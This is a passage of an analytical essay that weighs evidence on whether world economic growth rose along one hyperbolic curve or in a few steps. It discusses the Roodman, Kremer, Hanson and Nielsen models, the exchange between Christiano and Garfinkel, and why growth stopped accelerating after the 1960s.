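Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who wrote the *Hyperbolic growth* post discussed earlier, raised a more serious problem in the comments on Garfinkel's review. He doubted that the counts can track population growth while people are changing how they live and what objects they make. A farming village may leave many more datable remains per person than a band of hunters. The counts would then be least reliable during the transition to farming, the period that matters most to Garfinkel's argument.

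Christiano also questioned the explanation of the bursts, because the supposed turning points fall at different dates in different series and because models of continuous but random growth often produced similar-looking curves in his own experiments. Garfinkel replied that the trigger was the same in each region, but he conceded that archaeologists might be dating the start of "intensive" farming by the rise in population itself. He saw about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost completely uninformative on this question, and he thought the other datasets were probably uninformative.

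### How much depends on a single number

Christiano accepted Garfinkel's main complaint about the traditional figures. He noted that the apparent acceleration after AD 1 could vanish if the estimate for that year were wrong by a factor of 1.5, and he thought the real error could easily be larger.

The effect is easy to check with Kremer's figures, which both De Long and Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, reproduce: 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 170 million in AD 1. De Long's table has 425 million for 1500. The bottom row below replaces only the middle figure with 300 million, as an illustration:

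| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.0375% (doubling in 1,850 years) | 0.061% (doubling in 1,130 years) |
| 300 million | 0.043% (doubling in 1,610 years) | 0.023% (doubling in 2,990 years) |

The growth rate rises by more than 60% in the top row and falls by nearly half in the bottom row. Raising the estimate for AD 1 makes growth faster before that date and slower after it. The two rates are equal if the AD 1 population was about 231 million, so an error of 36% is enough to remove the acceleration. An error of that size would not be unusual for populations that nobody counted.

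The estimates for 5000 BC differ by far more than this. Most authorities put the population at about 5 million, but De Long mentions that Kenneth Blaxter's estimate is about eight times as high. If the population was 5 million, it grew by 0.004% a year over the preceding five thousand years and by 0.07% a year over the next five thousand. If it was 40 million, the rates were 0.046% and 0.029%. Blaxter is an outlier, but the agreement among the others is weak evidence against him if they rely on the same sources.

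The acceleration after 1500 is much harder to attribute to errors in the data. Population grew by an average of 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and 1500, and by 0.34% a year between 1500 and 1900, when it reached 1,625 million. Even if the population in 1500 was really 850 million, twice the estimate, growth after 1500 would still be more than three times as fast as before. There is little doubt that world growth eventually sped up, but the data are too poor to show whether it had been speeding up for thousands of years before 1500.

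### What the English records add

England has some of the best economic records for the centuries before 1800. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues used them to estimate annual output sector by sector in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (2010). For arable farming, they multiplied the estimated area of each crop by its yield per acre, then subtracted the grain farmers kept for seed and animal feed. The yields come from the accounts of medieval manors, then from probate inventories, which list what farmers owned when they died, and later from farm accounts. For industry and services, the researchers combined whatever indicators of output they could find.

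The manorial accounts and inventories are real records of production, but estimating output from them still requires assumptions. The accounts end in 1492 and the inventories begin in 1553, leaving a gap of about 60 years. The medieval yields come from land that lords farmed directly, and historians disagree about whether peasants' yields were higher or lower. The researchers assumed they were the same.

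They find that income per person grew by 0.20% a year in England between 1270 and 1700 and by 0.48% a year in Great Britain between 1700 and 1870. Their 2015 book also concludes that English income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. If so, late medieval England was already well above bare subsistence, and the assumption of constant subsistence income before 1500 is wrong at least for England.

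However, higher income per person doesn't necessarily mean better technology. Much of the English growth before 1700 came during the Black Death of the fourteenth century, when the survivors had more land each. Income per person rose while population collapsed, which is the reverse of the relation De Long relied on. Daily real wages show no lasting rise over the whole period, and Broadberry and colleagues suggest that people may have earned more per year by working more days.

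Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to separate productivity from these effects. With a fixed amount of land, each additional worker adds less to output, so wages fall as population rises. In its simplest form, their model is

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log labour

The economists use the Black Death to estimate α, because it killed so many people for reasons unrelated to wages. From the changes between the 1340s and the 1360s, they estimate that α is 0.70, so 10% fewer workers meant wages about 7% higher. They can then calculate productivity from wages and population. English wages and population were both almost the same in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity had hardly changed. After 1630, wages were higher than the growing population would have allowed if productivity had stayed the same.

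Their full model, which adds capital and the response of population to wages, gives zero productivity growth before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The version published in 2025 still dates the start of growth to 1600. This is the most likely date, but their simpler model gives only a 73% probability that growth began before 1680. Still, the estimates are evidence that English productivity was rising well before the steam engine. They also fit the income figures fairly well, if medieval incomes rose because the population shrank and later seventeenth-century incomes rose because productivity grew.

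The size of the nineteenth-century acceleration is much less certain. The simplest model gives productivity growth of 19% per decade after 1810, nearly four times the estimate from the full model. They differ mostly because the full model allows land to become less important as coal replaced wood and muscle power, and classes the resulting gains as structural change, not productivity growth. Gregory Clark, using another method, had found that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

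The estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 doesn't rule out a very slow acceleration. Kremer's population figures for 1200–1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade, which falls within the simple model's 95% interval of −1% to 2% per decade for the years before 1600. Even with England's records, economists can't distinguish zero growth from the slow growth that a long, gradual acceleration would require.

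## Did world growth rise along one curve or in a few steps?

The early data are so uncertain that they allow very different accounts of how world growth sped up. Some researchers fit a single curve to the whole record. In their view, the growth rate rose with the size of the population or the economy all along, and the Industrial Revolution was the steep part of a very old trend. Others divide history into a few long eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate, and place nearly all the acceleration in the transitions between them.

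### The population equation of 1960

The single-curve view comes mainly from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who published their equation for world population in *Science* in 1960. Roodman retraces their reasoning. If two separate populations each grow by 1% a year, their total also grows by 1%, so exponential growth requires no contact between people. But people compete for land and food, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. The number of these interactions depends on how many people there are, so von Foerster and his colleagues let the growth rate depend on the size of the population. This gave them the growth equation from the first section, with population in place of output.

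They fitted it to 2,000 years of population estimates. The solution has the form

population = constant × (years left until the date of infinity)^(−1/B)

Once the date is chosen, the logarithm of population plotted against the logarithm of the years left should be a straight line, and an ordinary regression gives its slope. Roodman suspects that the date in November 2026 was chosen somewhat informally and the rest was then fitted. The fitted exponent, B, was about 1, which makes population inversely proportional to the time left. Population should therefore have doubled between 1926 and 1976, again by 2001 and again by 2014, but it has fallen far behind.

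Plots with a logarithmic time scale can make history look smoother than it was. In Roodman's plot of world output, which measures time backwards from 2050, the 50 years from 1950 to 2000 take up as much width as the 6,000 years from 10,000 BC to about 4000 BC, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle undulations around a straight line. The ecologist Edward Deevey drew a similar chart of population in 1960 and saw three separate waves in it, for toolmaking, farming and industry.

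### People, ideas and food

Von Foerster's equation describes a pattern but explains little about what drives it. Kremer's 1993 paper supplied a three-step mechanism, building on the model by Ronald Lee mentioned in the first section.

First, people produce food with technology and a fixed amount of land. If land accounts for a third of output, then

output = A·P^(2/3)

where A is the level of technology and P is population. Doubling the population raises output by only 59%, so output per person falls by about a fifth.

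Second, population adjusts to the food supply, as Malthus argued, until output per person is back at subsistence. Output per person is technology, A, divided by the cube root of population, P^(1/3). It stays constant only if population rises in proportion to the cube of technology, which means population's growth rate is three times technology's.

Third, people have ideas. Anyone can use an idea without using it up, so a population twice as large, with twice as many inventors, gives everyone twice as many new ideas. The general version of the model, which Garfinkel and Roodman discuss in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, is

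new technology per year = a·P^b·A^c

Here a is a constant, b measures how much more a larger population invents, and c measures how existing technology affects the search for new technology. If b and c are both 1, technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Population's growth rate is three times technology's, so it is also proportional to population, and B in the growth equation is 1.

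The acceleration does not depend on these exact values. Combining the three steps gives

B = b − (1 − c)/3

If b is 1 and existing technology doesn't help with further invention (c = 0), B is still two-thirds. B also stays above zero if c is moderately negative, which means that each idea makes the next one harder to find. But Roodman cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, from American data for 1930–2015, that corresponds to a c of about −2.1. With that value, B is −0.03 and the acceleration disappears. Garfinkel similarly pointed out that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. It is unknown whether a figure from modern research laboratories applies to Bronze Age farmers.

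Kremer had no output series that went back far enough, so he assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence and used population alone. He calculated the growth rate between successive dates from his population estimates, which begin in 1 million BC, and tested how well the population at the start of each interval predicted that rate. For the data up to 1960, he estimated a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Another version of the regression gave 1.03.

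Both figures are far above zero, but Garfinkel objected that they mostly reflect something everyone already knew. The sample includes the Industrial Revolution, and any series that grows slowly for a long time and then quickly will show faster growth at higher levels. He thought the real test of Kremer's theory was whether growth was already rising before industrialization, since rival theories also predict that it rose afterwards. Roodman thought this too harsh, because Kremer had also checked whether the errors around his curve looked random, and a badly wrong curve would tend to fail that check. Still, almost all of the regression's statistical power comes from the last few centuries, and Garfinkel's own fit to the figures before 1700, described in the previous section, couldn't rule out constant growth.

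He also found the mechanism too simple. If each idea makes the next a little harder to find, Kremer's theory implies that a hunter-gatherer population as large as today's, on an Earth big enough to support it, would soon innovate faster than people do now. He admitted that this example stretched the theory unfairly. Roodman replied that economists define "technology" broadly enough to include institutions and culture, and that larger populations may also stumble on better institutions faster. This broad definition makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any cause of growth then counts as technology.

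### Adding random shocks

Kremer's regression adds one random error to each interval, as if chance struck once at the end. In his own model, though, a plague early in a century would leave fewer people to have ideas, which would slow growth in the following decades, so the error for the century should include all these after-effects. Roodman's model lets shocks arrive continuously and feed into later growth. In simplified form,

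growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is GWP and δ is a constant rate of loss or gain, usually a loss, since buildings decay and people forget skills. Running the equation many times from the same starting point gives many possible histories. In some of them people invent the wheel a thousand years earlier, and in some never.

Roodman fitted the model to several versions of the GWP series. He preferred to use only every tenth year after 1950, because recoveries from short-term booms and slumps in the yearly figures can make B look lower than it is.

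| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million BC–2019, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BC–2019, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BC–2019, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| 10,000 BC–2000, same series | 0.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BC–2000, De Long's series | 0.52 | 2022 |

In the preferred version, the standard error is 0.05 for B and about eight years for the median explosion date. Starting from 2019 GWP, the estimated chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. No forecast from some three dozen uncertain data points deserves that much confidence. The estimate assumes that the equation is right and will remain so.

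The last three rows give a better idea of how far to trust the dates. The date from De Long's series has already passed. In Roodman's own series, adding the data for 2000–2019 moved the median date for infinity from 2031 to 2047, a delay of 16 years from about 20 years of new data.

Roodman also tested whether errors in the early data could have produced his result. He lowered all the GWP figures together, the oldest by the most, and then raised them in the same way. The median moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. But because this test shifts every early figure in the same direction, it doesn't check for an error in a single figure, such as the estimate for AD 1. That possibility is more worrying, since the previous section showed that such an error could remove the early acceleration entirely.

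The model's errors also follow a pattern. If the model were right, actual output should land at random in the upper and lower parts of the forecast range. Instead, the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 land higher and higher in that range, and those since 1960 land lower and lower. Fitted only to data up to 1700, the model gives about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820. One such miss would mean little, but long runs of high and then low results suggest that growth rose faster in the nineteenth century than the curve predicts, and that something has since held it back.

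The model fits other measures less well. When Roodman applied it to GWP per person, B jumped to 1.7, and the typical simulated history starting in 10,000 BC reached infinity by 6600 BC. He had warned that the model suits total output better, since people do not invest income per person in itself. But income per person is the closer measure of technology, and a smooth curve has trouble reproducing its long flat stretch and sudden rise. When fitted to the full series from 1 million BC, the model gives a 98% chance that growth never takes off from the tiny economy of that date.

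Roodman decisively rejects the hypothesis that the growth rate has been constant throughout history, apart from random shocks, but hardly anyone in this debate believes that. The serious alternative is that the growth rate changed a few times, and he did not fit a model of that kind.

### A straight line through world output

*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2016) makes the boldest claim for a single curve, using Maddison's estimates of world GDP. If growth is hyperbolic with B equal to 1, one divided by GDP falls along a straight line and reaches zero on the date when GDP would become infinite. Nielsen found such a line from AD 1000 to about 1955, which would reach zero in 1972. He concluded that there was never a takeoff and that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth.

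An industrial revolution would be hard to see on this plot, because taking reciprocals spreads out small numbers and crowds large ones together near zero. Nielsen's fitted line runs from a GDP of about $120 billion in the year 1000 to about $6,800 billion in 1955, in 1990 dollars. The period from 1000 to 1500, when output doubled, accounts for 52% of the line's drop, while the period from 1820 to 1955, when output rose almost ninefold, accounts for 14%. Halving the 1950 GDP figure would move its point only a quarter as far as raising the 1000 figure by a tenth.

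The plot could therefore hide a very large step. Suppose that world output followed Nielsen's curve until 1820, then grew at a constant 1.6% a year and met the curve again in 1955. The growth rate would have more than doubled suddenly in 1820 and then stopped rising, which is the reverse of Nielsen's claim. By the late 1880s, output would be about two-thirds above his curve. Yet on the reciprocal plot, the two paths would never be more than 4% of the graph's height apart.

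Nielsen notes that reciprocals magnify deviations at small values. He also shows the data on a logarithmic scale, which is a fairer test, and calls the fit there remarkably good. But Maddison gives only five estimates of world output between 1000 and 1820, and Nielsen chose where each line begins and ends. The world line leaves out AD 1, where the estimate is 77% away from it, and stops when growth begins to fall short of it. The line for Western Europe covers 1500 to 1900, and the line for the countries of the former Soviet Union covers AD 1 to 1870. Africa needs two lines, with a switch around 1820 to a path he calls 4.2 times faster.

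In a later collection, *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, Nielsen (2017) extended the analysis much further back and found three hyperbolic stages separated by two transitions. Even on this view, one curve does not fit all of human history.

### Growth as a sequence of eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built the best-known model of growth in steps. His working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) treats the world economy as a combination of parts that each grow exponentially. If one sector doubles every 900 years and a second, tiny at first, doubles every 15, total output grows at about the slow rate for a long time. Growth accelerates only as the second sector catches up with the first and overtakes it, then stays at the fast rate.

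Hanson fitted this idea to De Long's output series, after replacing the oldest population figures and extending the series to 2 million BC. With a simple sum, he needed four exponentials. Three of them had an obvious meaning, but the fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So he tried a formula in which the changeovers can be sharp or gradual:

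combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old era and y that of the new one. If a equals 1, this is a simple sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very slow. Economists use the same formula to describe how easily one input can replace another. Three eras were then enough:

| Era | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Increase in output credited to the era |
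|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 580-fold so far |

The estimate of *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming, which was a sharp switch, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which was very slow. Hanson found this reasonable because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farmers' tools.

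Hanson also looked for signs of the industrial era inside the older economy. The number of scientific journals had doubled roughly every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. A new era could thus begin as a small, fast-growing activity that hardly affects total output. He regarded the growth in journals as only weak evidence that the spread of scientific knowledge drives industrial growth.

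When Hanson fitted the four-term sum only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold increase in his series. The three-era version, which he preferred, predicted a 22-fold rise. Both comparisons use De Long's preferred series, so part of the increase that the model matches comes from De Long's adjustment for new goods.

The preferred version has done less well since. It puts the world only halfway through a change to a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 11% a year. Its parameters imply growth of about 5% a year around 2000 and 5.5% by 2020. According to Roodman, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Adding 0.7 points for De Long's adjustment still leaves growth well below what the model implies. Roodman's curve and Hanson's eras both implied faster growth in recent decades than the world has had.

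### How to choose between them

Hanson's curves fit the data much more closely than a hyperbola does, but they also have more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier to achieve. He reports an average error of 1.7% with three eras and 1.8% with the four-term sum, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Each of his versions has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has three, or two if its exponent is fixed, and Roodman's model has four.

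Christiano made this objection in his exchange with Garfinkel. Suppose someone considers one long acceleration and three exponentials equally likely before looking at the data. Three exponentials cover many more possible histories, because the growth rates and the dates of change can all vary. Each particular version must therefore start with a lower probability, and the best-fitting version has to fit the data better than the simple curve by enough to make up for that.

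He thought it did the opposite in the period with the best data. After 1500, growth rose over several centuries, and he said three exponentials fit that rise "terribly". Hanson's results partly support him. A simple sum of three exponentials fit visibly much worse than four, and Hanson could get back to three only by adding the parameter that stretches the change to industry over centuries. A change that slow is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration.

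Christiano also suspected circular reasoning. People take the three eras seriously because of a general sense that farming and industry were sudden breaks. He argued that if the early numbers are unreliable because historians guessed them, that sense deserves little trust either. He accepted one argument for a break at the start of farming. If total food is the food people find plus the food they make, growth can change quickly once they make more than they find. He knew of no equally good argument for a later sudden break.

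Garfinkel thought that growth within each of the three eras was probably messy rather than cleanly exponential, perhaps with a rough upper limit on its rate, and that the centuries around the Industrial Revolution were a single transition from one limit to a higher one. Output during such a transition need not follow a sum of exponentials, especially when industry spreads to different countries at different times, so the smooth rise after 1500 is not evidence against his view. He added that the population figures after 1500 are still partly guesswork, and that the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize in the Old World boosted population in a way that may never be repeated.

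His positive case rests on how different the two kinds of economy were. Before industry, most people farmed, and nearly all were poor and uneducated. Energy came mainly from plants and animals, goods and news travelled at the speed of wind or horses, and hardly anyone did organized research. There is also some support from today's poorest countries, where bad institutions can hold growth down for decades and growth can surge when those institutions change, without any matching change in population.

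Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, because unless all of them changed together, their effects would average out into a gradual rise. Garfinkel answered that they did change at about the same time and probably triggered one another. He cited the historian Robert Allen's account, in which growing trade made English wages unusually high. High wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines eventually made growth self-sustaining. But Christiano considered an acceleration that began with trade, before the supposed tipping point, to be most of what he wanted to predict.

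Roodman argued that the whole exchange had a problem, because without explicit assumptions about how errors arise, it is unclear what it means for three exponentials to fit better than one curve. If a researcher says only that population equals some curve plus an error, any curve fits perfectly, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error absorbs whatever is left over. The claim becomes testable only when the researcher also says how the errors arise, for instance that they are independent of each other and average zero. If a curve then levels off in 1950 while the population goes on rising, every later error will be positive, which counts against the curve. Apart from Kremer, Roodman had found nobody before him who fitted a model of very long-run growth on explicit assumptions of this kind.

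He also thought that Garfinkel had partly tested the wrong thing. In much of the review, Garfinkel tested whether growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, although any B above zero is enough for hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. He said that with accurate data he would count the hypothesis as consistent with the record if B, estimated for the period from 5000 BC to 1700, was not significantly below 0.5.

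The errors of Roodman's model come in long runs, which is a problem for the single curve by his own standard. He conceded that growth may best be described as accelerating in episodes, and he gave considerable weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he thought this account lacked a theory to explain the episodes. Taken literally, Hanson's equation means that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago, each growing at its own fixed rate. The equation makes growth depend on the date, whereas a proper theory would explain how the present state of the economy produces the next change. Hanson suggested one such theory, that a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy is large enough, or that people in a larger economy make more attempts to find one. This would tie the steps to the size of the economy and make the model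 a lumpy version of the single curve.

The evidence does not settle whether world growth rose along one curve or in a few steps. A single smooth curve with only independent shocks around it is probably wrong, because growth rose too quickly in the nineteenth century and too slowly after 1960. But three eras of constant growth rates, with abrupt changes between them, fit the centuries since 1500 no better. The remaining possibilities are that growth accelerated in irregular bursts or that it rose in one long transition. Choosing between them would require knowing whether growth was rising before 1500.

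### When the next jump would come

Both views allow for another acceleration but differ on its timing. Roodman's curve implies that it should already be under way and that output becomes infinite around 2047. He doesn't take the infinity literally, but he concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He considers AI the most plausible cause if output does rise enormously.

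Christiano thinks the time before a significant acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the economy's current doubling time, so each doubling of output brings a real chance of one. By the doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth*, output doubled three times between 1570 and 1900 and has doubled about three times since 1960. By this measure, the last sixty years without an acceleration count as much as 330 years without one would have in the earlier period. Christiano agrees that the long slowdown makes stagnation more likely than the old pattern alone would suggest. His answer to whether growth will take off soon is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

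Hanson derived his forecast from the jumps between eras. Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as foraging output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. He estimated the date from how much each era had raised output before the next one took over. If industry raised output by as much as foraging or farming had, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. When he instead measured how much each era's own part of the economy grew while it dominated, he got 2067 or 2075. To get a third precedent, he added the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years, although he admitted that brain size isn't output.

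With so few precedents, small changes in the model change the forecast a lot. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) expected a change within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000 he had settled on one to three weeks, within the next century. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) gave a doubling time of days but wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he forecast that the economy would double every month or faster within a century or so.

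Garfinkel reasons that if growth has jumped twice, a simple guess from that record alone would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though lower than the single curve implies. He offers no date, and because the guess covers the whole future, we can infer very little from it about the next few decades.

The growth figures might give almost no warning of a jump like Hanson's. In his example, the new era first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% above its usual level, so growth of 4% would become about 4.2%. The year before, the rate is less than 0.4% above its usual level. By 2047, unless the new era has run into some limit, output has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040.

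## Why did the acceleration of world growth stop?

World output grew faster in the 1960s than in any decade since. The averages below come from Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*, which combines the World Bank's yearly output estimates with the UN's population figures. The World Bank's series starts in 1960, so the 1950s are missing, and Worldometer's first growth rate is for 1962.

| Average growth per year | World real GDP | Population | GDP per person |
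|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–1969 | 5.4% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 1970–1979 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 1980–1989 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1990–1999 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 2000–2009 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 2020–2023 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

GDP growth and population growth both peaked in 1964, at 6.6% and 2.25%. Roodman's date for the population peak, 1968, must come from different estimates. GDP per person grew fastest in 2021, by 5.4%, but only because it had fallen by 3.8% in the first year of the pandemic. Its next-fastest years were 1964 and 1973, at a little over 4%.

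Growth has stayed modest since 2023. World GDP per person rose by 1.9% in 2024, according to the World Bank series *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, republished by FRED. The World Bank estimates that total GDP grew by 2.7% in 2025, as investingLive (2026) reported. The World Bank (2026) forecasts growth of 2.6% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027, and warns that this would make the 2020s the weakest decade for growth since the 1960s. It repeated the warning in June, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

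If growth had followed the accelerating curve with B at 0.55, it would have reached about 13% a year in the 2010s, because output was about five times as large as in the 1960s. Instead, growth fell by 2.3 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s. Slower population growth accounts for about 0.9 points of the fall, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest.

Total growth has been close to 3% in every full decade since 1980. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, population growth fell by a third while growth per person rose by two-thirds. On its own, the rise in growth per person could be mistaken for an acceleration in technology.

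### Catch-up growth in the world series

World growth is an average over countries at very different levels of technology, so it can speed up while growth in the frontier economies slows down. For example, a rich region might start out producing 80 units a year and a poorer one 20, both with constant populations. The rich region is at the frontier and grows by 2% a year for 25 years, then by 1.75% for another 25, then by 1.5%. The poorer region copies the rich region's technology and grows by 5% a year throughout.

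| | Start | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the rich region | 80 | 131 | 203 |
| Output of the poorer region | 20 | 68 | 229 |
| Growth of the rich region from then on | 2.0% | 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Growth of the poorer region from then on | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| World growth | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

World growth rises by almost a third because the fast-growing region makes up more of the total each year. That region has not sped up, and the frontier has slowed by a quarter. Once the fast-growing region has caught up, it will have nothing left to copy and its growth will drop to the frontier rate. World growth will then fall from 3.4% to 1.5% without any change in the pace of invention.

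Something similar has been happening since the 1980s. In the four decades to 2022, output grew by more than 5% a year in South Asia and by 4.9% in East Asia and the Pacific, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how global GDP has changed over the past 40 years* (2022). Worldometer's figures for 2023 put Asia's share of world output at 35% and its growth at 4.2%, against 2.8% in Northern America and 0.7% in Europe. That would mean Asia contributed more than half of the world's growth that year. Meanwhile American TFP growth was falling, as an earlier section showed.

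Catch-up growth also raised the peak in the 1960s. Between 1960 and 1969, GDP per person grew by 4.0% a year in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by 3.3% a year in the United States (calculated from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for OECD Members* and *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*). Since the OECD average includes the United States, the other members must have grown faster than 4.0%. Many of them were still adopting American methods and recovering from the war. Part of the slowdown in the 1970s therefore came from the end of this earlier round of catching up.

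Measured world growth also depends on how much weight poorer countries get. The World Bank's constant-dollar figures don't adjust for differences in living costs (Our World in Data, *GDP per capita*, 2025), so they understate output in poorer countries, where many goods and services cost less. If prices in the example's poorer region were half those in the richer one, adjusting for them would raise its initial output from 20 units to 40 and initial world growth from 2.6% to 3.0%. This is probably the main reason Roodman's series grows by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, while Worldometer's grows by 3.0%.

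### Fewer children, fewer inventors

Catch-up growth explains some of the changes since 1960, but not why growth stopped accelerating. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, traces this to the birth rate. Alexander calls the essay "very speculative" and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano.

The argument is that the feedback between population and ideas that von Foerster and Kremer described could break down in two ways. First, biology limits how fast population can grow, however much food there is. Christiano suggested that technology began to outpace this limit in England and Holland around 1650, so that incomes could rise. Second, people in the twentieth century began choosing to have fewer children than they could afford to feed, a change that demographers call the demographic transition.

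After that, a richer society no longer automatically produced more inventors. It produced more machines, and a tractor can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything. Alexander concludes that growth stopped accelerating because there was no longer a "surefire way to convert money into researchers". (He adds that AI might provide one.)

The date of 1960 and the idea that growth was on course for a singularity both come from a fitted curve. Alexander plots the doubling time of world output against the number of years before 2020, with both on logarithmic scales, and sees a nearly straight line until about 1960. He admits that 2020 is an arbitrary choice. As on Roodman's plot, the logarithmic time scale stretches the most recent decades. If he had counted back from 2100, the years from 1960 to 2010 would be only a quarter as wide, and the bend after 1960 would be less obvious. He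 reports a similar pattern when he plots doubling time against output instead, which avoids this problem.

The early part of the trend line is a bigger problem. Alexander writes that an ancient Egyptian or a Roman with modern methods would have forecast a singularity in the early twenty-first century. That claim depends on estimates of ancient output, which could easily be wrong by enough to remove the acceleration. His graph of income per person leaves out the periods when income fell, and he calls it "really sketchy". For Britain, he finds a rough fit to a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850.

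The claim about births doesn't depend on the curve. Alexander gives no fertility data, but the population figures support him. Between 1964 and 2023, world GDP per person nearly tripled, while population growth fell from 2.25% to 0.88% a year. By the relation De Long found in the figures up to the Second World War, such a rise in income should have raised population growth by several percentage points. Death rates also fell over this period, so the birth rate must have fallen even more than population growth did.

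But the timing doesn't fit the slowdown of the 1970s. A child born in 1965 was unlikely to start work as a researcher before the late 1980s. By then, growth in world GDP per person had already fallen, from 3.3% a year in the 1960s to 1.2% in the 1980s. Nearly all researchers working in the 1980s had been born before population growth peaked. Fewer births reduced total GDP growth almost at once by slowing population growth, but they could reduce the supply of inventors only decades later.

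The supply of inventors had not begun to shrink either. The number of American researchers was rising far faster than the population, according to Jones's 1995 figures. Alexander briefly mentions this and a possible reason why growth did not speed up too: the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more work.

### Why steady growth may need ever more researchers

Economists have built this explanation into what they call semi-endogenous growth theory. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes its central equation as

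growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, perhaps because some make the same discoveries. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as ideas accumulate. If β is zero, the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as ideas accumulate, unless the number of researchers rises enough to make up for it.

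For growth to be steady, the right-hand side must stay constant, so R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. In terms of growth rates, λ times the growth of researchers must equal β times the growth of ideas:

growth of ideas = (λ/β) · growth of researchers

With λ at 1 and β at 3, ideas can grow by 1% a year only if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. If the number of researchers stayed constant, growth that began at 1% would fall to 0.4% after 50 years and 0.25% after 100.

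This forecast is much gloomier than Alexander's. He expects a constant growth rate once the population stops growing, but in this model that happens only if β is zero. If β is positive and the research community stays the same size, the growth rate falls towards zero, even if that community is large and well funded.

The semi-endogenous model has essentially the same equation for ideas as Kremer's model, with β equal to 1 − c, but it treats population differently. In Kremer's model, output determines population, and growth explodes if λ and β are both 1. In the semi-endogenous model, population grows at rate n whatever the level of output, so the same equation, with the same λ and β, makes ideas settle into steady growth at rate n instead of exploding.

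The model also includes a term for how much ideas raise output. Jones combines this term with λ and β into a single number, γ, and finds that income per person eventually grows at a rate of γ times n. The share of people who do research can't exceed 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. He warns against applying this result to individual countries, because a country like Luxembourg can use ideas invented elsewhere.

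More research can still raise growth for a while. Jones considers an economy whose normal rate of growth in ideas is 1% and whose actual rate has jumped to 2%, perhaps because a larger share of people now do research. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years if β is 3, but only after 203 years if β is 0.2. A high β makes it easier to understand Jones's 1995 finding that growth could look unaffected by a huge rise in research.

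### How much harder has progress become?

The main evidence for a positive β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. If β were zero, research productivity would not trend downward as knowledge accumulated.

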